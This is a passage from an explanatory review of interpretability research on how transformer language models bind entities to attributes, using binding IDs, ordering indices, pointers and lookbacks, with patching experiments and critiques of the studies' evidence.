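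W can also discard information, and it has to be inverted before unbinding. Zhang and McCoy fitted tables with 4,096 entries to networks with hidden states of only 256 dimensions, then used a stabilised approximate inverse of W to map the hidden states back to tables. They do not firmly explain why this often works, but suggest that the tables may not use all 4,096 dimensions. This is true of their digit sequences, where 20 possible tokens and six positions give only 120 different pairs, which can span at most 120 dimensions.

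The size of the vectors also affects what a good fit can show. When Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to language models, for example, they used sentences with 77 occupations and five verbs in three roles, and gave the fillers 128 dimensions and the roles four. With this many dimensions, all the fillers can be linearly independent, and so can all the roles, so the fitted formula could reproduce any slot matrices and any list of pair vectors. A close fit therefore shows only that the representation is a sum of contributions from the subject, verb and object. To show that the network builds those contributions from reusable parts, researchers would need the formula to predict pairs they left out of the fit.

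## Shared tags that mark which items belong together

A transformer doesn't always have to pack a pair into one vector, because each item already has a token of its own. Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome. When the model later has to complete "Bob lives in", something in its activations must connect Bob to Rome rather than Paris. The weights cannot supply the connection, since it holds only in this prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. On their account, the four tokens hold

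- Alice: f_E(Alice) + b_E(1)
- Paris: f_A(Paris) + b_A(1)
- Bob: f_E(Bob) + b_E(2)
- Rome: f_A(Rome) + b_A(2)

Here f is the token's content, b is its tag, and the subscripts E and A stand for entity and attribute. The tags on Alice and Paris are different vectors that the model treats as a match. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that certain attention heads make this comparison.

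On this account, Rome's token contains nothing about Bob himself. This is a substantial claim because an attention head could easily have copied Bob's name to Rome's token, which would give the token a feature such as "where Bob lives".

### Moving activations between prompts

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The prompts said that each person lived in the capital of some country and asked which city one of them lived in, so the model also had to recall the capital. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on two prompts with different people and countries. They then used the first country's activations from one prompt to replace the first country's activations in the other, at every layer. They kept all other activations in the context fixed, so any effect had to come directly from the replaced token.

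Suppose the second prompt puts Carol in the capital of Japan. If the token for "Japan" held "Carol's country", nothing would link Japan to Alice when the token was moved into her prompt. If it held "Japan" plus the first tag, the model should now place Alice in Tokyo. It did, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. Replacing the person also worked. When both the person and the country came from the other prompt, the model answered correctly about the new person, and its predictions for Alice were spread almost evenly over the options. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability.

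A model that matched the first person to the first country by their positions in the text would also pass this test. To rule that out, the researchers used a feature of the LLaMA models and of Pythia, another open-weight family. These models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position when attention compares a query with a key and do not write it into the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore make attention treat a token's activations as if they came from elsewhere in the prompt.

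Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the two people, then those of the countries. If position in the text determined the pairing, a full swap should have exchanged the answers. Swapping the people changed almost nothing. Swapping the countries made the country that moved later in the text slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a bias, since rotary embeddings tend to weaken attention to distant tokens, and correct for it when measuring accuracy by subtracting each answer's median log probability.

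### Swapping the tags

Nobody can observe a tag on its own, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. One averages the activations of the second country over many prompts and subtracts the average for the first:

Δ_A = mean(second country) − mean(first country) ≈ b_A(2) − b_A(1)

The countries themselves are random, so their content averages out. Adding Δ_A to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags and leave their content alone. A similar vector, Δ_E, exchanges the people's tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated both from 500 samples and measured how often the model still gave the answer that the prompt supports:

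| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model choosing at random between the two possible answers would score about 0.5, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, even though all four tokens then had new tags. The model evidently depends on whether two tags match and hardly at all on which tag a pair has.

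Tags do not have to come from a fixed list. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors built from weighted sums of tag differences. Accuracy recovered whenever the two new tags were far enough apart, even for sums with negative weights, but stayed near 50% when the tags were close together.

The same tags also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.33, the researchers erased the tags from the capitals task and inserted tag differences estimated on other material. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the capitals task itself, 0.87 with those from a version that listed all the people before all the countries, 0.80 with those from sentences about favourite foods, and 0.71 with those from coloured shapes. It fell to 0.47 with differences from short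 biographies, where each attribute is a whole sentence. Random vectors gave 0.31.

The model could also reason from the exchanged pairs. In a harder task, the question listed the favourite colours of people living in various cities, and LLaMA-65B had to infer a named person's favourite colour from that person's city. It scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people before any exchange. Exchanging one set of tags reduced both scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, and exchanging both sets brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77.

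Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their interventions became more reliable as the models grew. They also tested statements with three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and swapping one set of tags again reduced accuracy to 0.03 or below. But in each of these tests the two statements had one part in common, so the tags still had to separate only two pairs.

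They found one exception, in Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model. They gave it labelled options, "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied in activations from a prompt with the two letters swapped, but only at the end of each option's word and the space after it. This switched the model's answer almost every time, which shows that the model had stored the letter directly with the option. If those tokens had held only the option and a tag, their activations would have been the same in both prompts and copying them would have had no effect.

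### From tags to order numbers

In the capitals prompts, the first person always goes with the first country and the second person with the second. Even the version that lists all the people first keeps this order. The difference vectors therefore measure "second minus first" and cannot show whether the model assigns arbitrary tags or records the order of the pairs.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that models bind entities to attributes using the order in which they appear. In an entity-tracking task, where the model must track facts such as Box Z containing coffee, the paper locates a subspace of the activations that mainly encodes this order information, which it calls the ordering ID. It finds that intervening in this subspace changes which attribute the model binds to which entity.

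This is compatible with the position experiment, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the tokens' apparent positions only after the model had computed their activations. If the model had already counted the pairs and written "second" into the residual streams of Bob and Rome, the change would leave that record intact.

Order is a poor guide to which items belong together in longer prompts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by order worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context, but became diffuse and unreliable in the middle, where the models relied on two further mechanisms with sharper signals. Feng and Steinhardt's prompts had only two or three pairs each, so almost no items were in the middle.

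### A grid of entities and relations

A single index is also not enough when each person has several attributes. Suppose Brad was born in Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit. A tag for "first person" would mark all four cities as Brad's without showing how each one relates to him. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that each attribute's token carries two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, both numbered in order of introduction. Each combination of the two indices is a cell. Houston would have the indices [1, 2], and if Gary is introduced second and lives in Berlin, Berlin would have [2, 2].

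They tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with short stories in five domains, such as cities, jobs and manufactured products. A typical story had three entities and four relations, which makes twelve cells. They generated 1,000 stories per domain by using a program to fill in templates and GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the results as more natural prose.

To find the indices, Dai and colleagues collected the activation of every attribute token at layer 15 and labelled it with the token's entity and relation indices. They then used partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. The signal was strongest between layers 10 and 20. Plotted along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with the entity index increasing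 along one axis and the relation index along the other.

To test whether the model uses these indices, Dai and colleagues swept each attribute's activation across the grid. If W is the matrix that projects an activation h onto the first two directions, and p is a target point in that plane, the new activation is

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

If the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors and α = 1, then h* projects exactly onto p and everything outside the plane stays the same. Berlin's token can therefore move out of its cell and still represent Berlin.

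They repeated this for 10,000 target points, each time giving the model an example pair and asking it to complete another, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin. They used this format because a direct question about where Jose lives would have let the model look for a matching phrase in the story. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation lay inside Berlin's cell, and declined smoothly as the activation moved away. Together, the attributes divided the plane into regions arranged roughly like the grid. In some domains a few regions were missing, which Dai and colleagues attribute to sparse sampling, poorly chosen settings and the use of only two dimensions.

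As a control, they took an activation's coordinates on the grid, Wh, and added a multiple of them back, either along the grid's own directions or along random ones:

h + αWᵀWh, compared with h + αW_randᵀWh

As α increased, the first intervention sharply reduced accuracy and the second had almost no effect. This comparison is fairly weak, since most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are irrelevant to any particular task. It shows that the grid's directions matter, but possibly for some reason other than the indices. Shifting an index by one step gives better evidence. When the researchers moved the example attribute (Perm, in the question above) to the next relation index, the original answer's score fell and the score of Jose's attribute under the next relation rose.

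### Order or meaning

The second relation index could stand for "the second thing mentioned about this person" or for a relation such as "lives in". In the first of two experiments on this question, Dai and colleagues left the description of the first person alone and shuffled the order of attributes for the other two. If the index depended only on an attribute's position within each description, Gary's first-mentioned city would get index 1 even if it was the city he disliked. But a projection learned from the original stories still predicted the original indices in the shuffled stories, with an R² of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. The relation index therefore seems largely to follow the relation, with its number set when the relation first appears. The R² covers both indices, though, and shuffling affects only the relation index, so the figure for relations alone may be lower.

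The second experiment varied the meanings of the relations. Each person had four jobs, and each story grouped the relations by meaning in one of three ways: two similar relations followed by two others, one followed by three, or three followed by one. In one story, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Dai and colleagues projected the jobs' activations onto the grid they had learned from the ordinary stories and compared every pair. The similarities followed the grouping by meaning, and the pattern was much less clear with a random projection. Order alone cannot explain this, because the second and third jobs belong to the same group in two of the patterns and to different groups in the other. The sample stories also have a "but" or "yet" near the change in meaning, so this break in the narrative may contribute to the effect.

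Their evidence that the indices are specifically ordinal is less convincing. They replaced the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 with other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, and found that the regression predicted those nearly as well. They conclude that the activations encode the order of the cells and not their numerical values. But a linear formula with five directions can assign almost any numbers to three entities and four relations, in any order, because three points span at most two dimensions and four span at most three, five in total. Decreasing or jumbled sequences might have worked just as well. The two-dimensional plots, where the indices run in sequence along each axis, are better evidence of order.

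The grid also shifts between domains. A projection learned from stories about cities was less accurate on some of the other domains, and Dai and colleagues improved its accuracy by adding the average difference between the two domains' activations. They computed this difference separately for every cell, so correcting an attribute's activation requires already knowing its cell. In some cases the difference vector alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activation did, which suggests that the correction supplies some of the information it is meant to reveal. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that tags transfer between tasks, because Feng and Steinhardt transferred differences between tags, and any offset that a task adds to all its tags cancels out when one tag is subtracted from another.

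Nearly all of these stories are artificial. In a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the signal when passages resembled the stories they had used for fitting.

### Whether a tag is a feature

Wattenberg and Viégas define "feature" broadly enough to include tags, yet they put the word in quotation marks when they discussed binding IDs. They argued that a tag encodes information by reference rather than by value, and so may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs. Bob's tag does not describe Bob, and it is useful only because another token has a matching one. In the experiment that exchanged both sets of tags, all four tokens got new tags, but the model's answers barely changed. Adding a "French text" vector to every token, by contrast, would be expected to change what a model writes.

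The later evidence makes tags partly interpretable. An ordering ID encodes a fact about the prompt, such as Bob being the second person introduced, and the relation index partly reflects what the relation means. But someone who tried to label a tag by collecting the text that activates it would find people, boxes and colours with little in common except their place in a sequence.

It makes more sense to treat a tag as a coordinate than as a feature in the usual linear picture, where a coefficient measures how strongly something is present. On the grid, the third entity lies further along the same axis than the second, but that does not mean more of anything is present. Zero has no special meaning either, because one could add the same vector to every tag and subtract it from every content vector without changing any activation. For the same reason, experiments can recover only the differences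 between tags. This view fits poorly with dictionary methods such as SAEs, which are designed to find vectors that are usually absent.

### Two bindings on one token

An attribute that appears in one relation needs only one entity index and one relation index, which the model can add to the token's content. Addition fails when the same token belongs to two such pairs. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" is the object of both verbs. Adding the indices for Alice, "prepares", Bob and "consumes" gives the same total as if Bob prepared the food and Alice consumed it. Tensor products had the same problem with the sentences about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. The earlier tokens can't do much to resolve the ambiguity either, because the model computes them before it has seen the object.

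Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, first examined whether one token can hold information about two entities at all. They gave the model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. At every full stop, a probe had to predict the traits of all the characters so far. The probe contained several linear classifiers, W₁ to W_K, and a separate router for each character that decided how much weight to give each classifier. For character e and activation h, its prediction was

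p_e = softmax(Σₖ α_{e,k} Wₖᵀh)

where the weights α_{e,k} also depend on h. With one classifier, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, averaged over all characters and positions. A second classifier raised this to 47.0%, and four reached 56.3%. Without any instruction to do so, one classifier had specialised in the character under description and another in the character just before. The probe was almost perfect on the current character and good on the previous one, but poor on most earlier ones apart from the first in the list.

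The two classifiers used nearly unrelated directions (their weights had a correlation of 0.11), as they would if the network stored the two characters in separate slots. The second slot doesn't seem to be a rotated copy of the first, though. An orthogonal slot matrix would preserve the similarities between traits, but the patterns of similarity in the two slots had a correlation of only 0.34.

If Bob follows Alice in a list, Bob's tokens also hold information about Alice, in a slot for the previous character. The model used this slot for some purposes. When Bogdan and Lindsey patched the tokens of the characters who followed Alice and another character, they changed the model's answer about who came after Alice. Steering the slot towards a trait opposite to Bob's made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbouring characters. But patching the slot had virtually no effect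 when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall character was called. The model answered those questions from Alice's own tokens, even though a probe could find the same information on Bob's.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested for two bindings directly by pairing the sentence about food with "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and having models complete statements about who prepares or consumes what. They used 100 such prompts with four completions each. A model that stored one binding per object and guessed the rest would score 75%. Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance. Much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made mistakes often. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the most capable models in the comparison, succeeded most consistently.

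Most of the models were almost perfect when each of the four facts had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the tokens for Alice and Bob can each hold one binding. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the difficulty comes from storing and retrieving two bindings at a single token. This is plausible, but the controls also use more common sentence patterns, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the gap.

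How the successful models do this is unknown because their activations are not public. They might combine each subject and verb into one vector, such as "Alice prepares", which would keep the pairs distinct when the vectors are added. They might put each pair in its own slot, or avoid the problem by storing one binding on "food" and the other on the full stop. The test also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that can write out its reasoning could first restate the sentence as two simpler ones.

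### How tags emerge in training

Large models differ in size, training data and architecture at once, which makes it hard to tell what leads them to develop tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to vary these factors separately. In their binding task, the network receives two entity-attribute pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must output "tall". The actual inputs were arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, so a network could not learn the answers in advance.

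They then tried to swap the binding ID at the query token. They averaged its activations over prompts that asked about the first entity, giving μ₁, and over prompts that asked about the second, giving μ₂. For a new question about the first entity, they replaced the activation x with

x − μ₁ + μ₂

A network that looks up the entity's tag and then finds the matching attribute should now output the other entity's attribute. Li and Webb call the proportion of prompts where this happens the flip rate. They estimated the two averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so vectors tied to particular tokens would not have worked.

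In a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, the flip rate was 100% when any token could serve as either an entity or an attribute. It fell to 44% when training gave every token a fixed role. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies.

Li and Webb also studied the effect of varied data with a second task, in which the network saw three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB and had to complete another sequence in the same pattern. They swapped the average activations for the two patterns at the third token and measured how often the network then followed the other pattern. The rate was near zero with 200 distinct training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens it was only 5%, even though the network completed new sequences correctly, so accuracy on new examples did not show which mechanism a network had learned. Training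 on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies did eventually develop the symbolic mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

Architecture made much less difference. Transformers with altered attention had flip rates of 90% or more on the pattern task, and a plain multilayer network with no attention reached 100% on both tasks. These results are limited evidence for binding, because the pairs always occupied the same places in a five-token input, so the difference between μ₁ and μ₂ could mean "output the fourth token instead of the second". Li and Webb changed the query but not the stored pairs, and they did not repeat Feng and Steinhardt's test of moving tokens to new positions. Their networks clearly learned to represent "first pair" and "second pair" independently of the tokens involved, but the stored attributes may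 not have carried tags.

The effect of model size also varies between experiments. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions worked better in larger pretrained models. On the pattern task with 50 tokens, however, a transformer with 86 million parameters had a flip rate of 0% when it first mastered the task, while one with about half a million had a rate of 96%. Li and Webb think the larger network first learned a statistical shortcut that the smaller one lacked the capacity to learn. Such shortcuts may be much less useful to a large language model, because ordinary text is far more varied than 50 tokens in two patterns.

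## How attention retrieves and updates a bound item

A tag helps a model only if attention can use it to find the right token. In one task from *Mixing Mechanisms*, John fills a cup with beer and Mary fills a glass with wine, and the question is "Who filled a cup with beer?" The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, so to produce "John" it needs an attention head there whose query vector matches the key at John's token more closely than it matches the key at Mary's.

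The obvious method would be to search for the name whose token contains "beer". This cannot work here, because John comes before the beer, so his token holds nothing about what he went on to do. On the account that Gur-Arieh and colleagues give, the model can take a longer route:

1. As the model reads the story, the token for "beer" attends to John and copies a pointer to him, which is a vector that a later query can match against John's key.
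2. The word "beer" in the question attends to "beer" in the story. The query and key match because both tokens represent the same thing, and the value contains the pointer.
3. The last token attends to "beer" in the question, presumably because the key there marks it as the item in question, and copies the pointer again.
4. The last token's query, which now includes the pointer, matches the key at John's token. The value there supplies his name.

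Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between chosen tokens in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, as it answered questions about which objects are in which boxes. When they blocked attention from the last token to the item named in the question, at layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 8% when they also blocked attention to the token after that item, which suggests that the model had copied some of the signal one token forward.

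For answers that come first in their pair, as John does, they also blocked the question's item from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it in layers 8 to 12, which reduced accuracy to 6%. Blocking its attention to the other member of the pair had no effect, so the question's item gets the pointer from its earlier mention and not directly from the answer.

The pointer is one of three ways to find an answer, which differ in what the last token holds when it begins its search:

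- Positional: it holds the group's place in the list, such as "first", and looks for an answer token with the same index.
- Lexical: it holds the paired item, such as "beer", and looks for an answer token that contains information about that item.
- Reflexive: it holds a pointer that originally came from the answer's own token.

Lexical retrieval suits questions such as "What did John put in the cup?" because "beer" comes after "John", so its token can hold his name. It also needs no earlier lookup, since the question already contains "John". Accuracy on such questions was still 90% when the researchers stopped the item in the question from attending to any entity in the list.

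### Pointers and entity tracking

In programming, a pointer is a stored address, which gives the location of some data instead of the data itself. Wattenberg and Viégas write the equivalent for a transformer as

tᵢ + Aᵣpⱼ

where tᵢ is a token's vector, pⱼ is a vector for position j, and Aᵣ is a matrix for the relation between the two tokens. This is additive matrix binding with a location in the slot instead of the item's content. The slot needs only enough information to tell positions apart, however much the token at position j contains, but the model then needs another attention step to fetch the content.

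Wattenberg and Viégas pointed to a circuit in LLaMA-7B as evidence that a trained model does something similar. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found the circuit in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "the apple is in Box F", and ended with "Box F contains the". They identified the heads involved with path patching, which replaces the signal from one head to another with the signal from a scrambled prompt. A connection matters if replacing its signal makes the correct answer much less likely.

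They ended up with 72 attention heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as for the full model. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored zero. The circuit works in four stages:

- At the first mention of the queried box's label, heads gather information from their own clause.
- At the label's second mention, in the question, heads collect the result.
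- At the last token, heads copy it again.
- Later heads at the last token use it in their queries to attend to the object, and copy the object's identity from there.

In a patching test, about 70% of the heads in each of the two middle stages carried a position rather than the object or the box's label. The researchers patched heads from a prompt whose answer was the third object, a computer, into one whose answer was the first object, a document. If the heads carried the object, the model should have output "computer". Instead, it tended to output "cross", the third object in the second prompt. The researchers could not establish what the earliest heads contribute.

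The vector pⱼ cannot be an ordinary position embedding, because LLaMA's rotary embeddings never enter the residual stream. The model must compute its own record of position, and the researchers had early evidence that it measures position relative to the list. That would make the pointer much the same as an ordering ID.

The circuit also persisted in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, where the same heads recovered at least 88% of the full model's accuracy. Two of these versions had been trained on arithmetic and tracked boxes more accurately than the original model, at 82%. Copying the outputs of the final retrieval heads from either version into the original model raised its accuracy to the same level.

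### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern, the lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of reference information. It puts one copy, the address, on a token that also holds something worth retrieving, the payload. The other copy is the pointer, which goes to a later token. For a pointer p and an address a, an attention head's score is proportional to

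(W_Q p) · (W_K a)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as these matrices map them to similar directions. When they match, the head copies the payload to the later token. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is useful because a model reading a story does not know what the question will be. It can store information with an address and leave the search until later.

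They found the pattern while studying how models keep track of what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

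On their account, the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance, then performs two lookbacks:

| | Pointer at the last token | Address at the drink's token | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Numbers of the character and object in the question | Numbers of the character and object that go with the drink | The drink's number |
| Answer lookback | The drink's number | The drink's number | The drink itself |

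The best evidence concerns the answer lookback. The researchers took a prompt whose answer was coffee, the second drink in its story, and replaced the activation at its last token with one from another prompt. The other story had different drinks, and its answer was tea, the first drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the last token already held the answer by then. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the patch had carried the answer's position but not the answer itself.

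To test the binding lookback, they used two stories with the same sentences in opposite orders. They replaced each drink's activation with that of the same drink in the other story, which changed the drink's numbers but not its identity. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when they patched layers 33 to 38. They also swapped the numbers at the characters' and objects' own tokens, in layers 20 to 34. This changed the answer only when they held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, much as swapping both sets of tags had left the answers unchanged in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment.

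The account is less complete when the correct answer is "unknown", the answer that makes this a test of belief. A question about Bob and the cup produces the pointer "first character, second object", which matches neither drink's address. The researchers' pseudocode has no step for a failed match. A real attention head must still put its attention weight somewhere, so something else in the network has to detect the failure.

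In some stories, Bob could observe Carla's actions, which makes "coffee" the right answer about the cup. For these stories, Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback, in which the sentence about who can see whom receives its own identifier. Patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched. They conclude that the sentence held an address and the later tokens held a pointer. However, the same gap would appear if the model copied the information directly but gradually across those layers. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's number, but stories with only two characters cannot settle this.

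### Why position fails in longer lists

To measure how retrieval by order weakens in the middle of a list, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups and designed pairs of prompts for which positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval would give different answers. One prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. The other reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They took the last token's activation from the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the first:

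| What the patched activation contributes | Match in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second" | Joe and jam | jam |
| The paired item "Ann" | Ann and ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pete and pie | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | Tim and tea | tea |

With 20 groups in Gemma-2-2b-it, position determined almost every answer at the start and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle. In the middle, the model relied mainly on reflexive retrieval for answers at the start of a group, on lexical retrieval for those at the end, and on both for those between. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one that position indicated.

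The pattern appeared in all nine models, although position became more effective in the larger Qwen models. In tests of Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it with 3 to 20 groups, position became steadily less reliable in the middle of the list as the number of groups grew. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

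One likely cause is that the model represents neighbouring positions too similarly. Probes could easily identify the first and last groups from their activations, but the activations for the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. If the vectors for "ninth" and "tenth" are nearly the same, a query for one will also match keys for the other, and the head will spread its attention over both. Names such as "Ann" and "Joe", by contrast, remain easy to distinguish however long the list is.

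The patching experiment could not at first distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the answer "pie". The researchers therefore replaced the answer in the second prompt with "cod", which was not in the first. If the activation already held the answer, patching it should have made the model say "cod". Only patching one layer later had this effect. The earlier layer evidently held a pointer that the model still had to follow, and this failed because the first prompt did not contain "cod".

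### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval would select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so position also raises the scores of nearby groups. Its width, σ, is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the number of groups. The term 1{…} is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

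They made 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in lists of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages, kept half of the rest for validation, and tested it on the other half. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2b-it on a task about musicians, where 1 means that the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 means that they do not overlap:

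| Prediction | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Bell curve around position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the full formula and exact position, but exact position does worse on average than assigning every group the same probability. The bell curve is a fairer comparison, and it shows that imprecise position explains a good deal, though clearly not everything. The formula also has 44 fitted numbers for a list of 20. Because it predicts averages, a score of 0.95 does not mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

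In an ordinary prompt, the three signals lead to the same group. For a question about Tim, these signals are his position, his name and any pointer. When the researchers made position match whichever other signal was dominant, the model consistently chose that group. A model can therefore answer well from the middle of a list even though its positional signal is unreliable there. When the researchers removed the items that the lexical and reflexive signals would have found, the model relied on position and often answered from a nearby group.

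### Changing what belongs together

A story can also change an entity's state. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. A transformer that reads from left to right cannot revise the vectors of earlier tokens, so the original statements still pair R with the rabbit. It could store the new contents in the vectors of the swap instruction's tokens, or work out the effect of the swap only when it reaches a question.

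Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, argue that models wait. If the boxes have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, swapping boxes i and j gives the rule

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

To answer a question about R, the model changes R's ID from 0 to ρ(0) = 1 and retrieves the sock, the object that originally had ID 1, so it doesn't need a complete list of the new contents.

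They tested two Gemma and two Llama models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Patching showed that the sock's identity travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt in the later layers. Information about the boxes took effect mainly after the swap instruction. Patching the full stop after that instruction, using a prompt with a different arrangement, affected the answer for only one box, while patching the final colon affected all three.

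Neither result fully rules out an early update. Every answer has to pass through the final colon, so a patch there should work whether the model updates early or late. The model might also store the new arrangement on the box names in the swap instruction instead of at the full stop. Still, the results fit an argument by Tang and colleagues (2026), which Oh and Demberg cite, that models gather the relevant changes in parallel once the question appears instead of updating their record after each change.

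Path patching identified 38 to 83 heads in each model. Using only these heads, the models answered 71–91% of questions correctly, compared with 71–100% for the full models and 34–38% for random sets of heads. Broadly, heads after the swap instruction pass on information about which boxes were swapped, and others use it to find the updated ID. A third group, the dereferencing heads, uses the ID at the final colon to direct attention to an object. When Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of the dereferencing heads with one from a prompt that required the other position, Gemma-9B's output shifted strongly towards the rabbit.

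They then tested whether these heads match IDs by comparing queries with keys. As with the tag differences in earlier work, they averaged the heads' query and key vectors for each ID over many prompts and used the differences to change one ID to another. Changing the query or the keys alone should redirect attention to the wrong item, and changing both should restore the match. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the wrong ID and attention to the right one:

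| Model | Change query | Change keys | Change both | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma-9B behaves as the matching account predicts. A value of 2.66 means the ratio rose about fourteenfold. Changing both sides cancelled the effect on attention, but the model's output still moved somewhat towards the wrong object. Oh and Demberg see the same pattern, though smaller, in Gemma-12B, but the evidence there is weak. Changing the query made the wrong ID receive the most attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction.

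In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention but changing the query did little. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. But a key affects attention only through its product with a query, so the Llama queries must contain something that responds to the change. The queries may match the name "Box S", which would resemble lexical retrieval. Oh and Demberg did not test for this, and they estimated their ID vectors by averaging over randomised names, which would remove such a signal.

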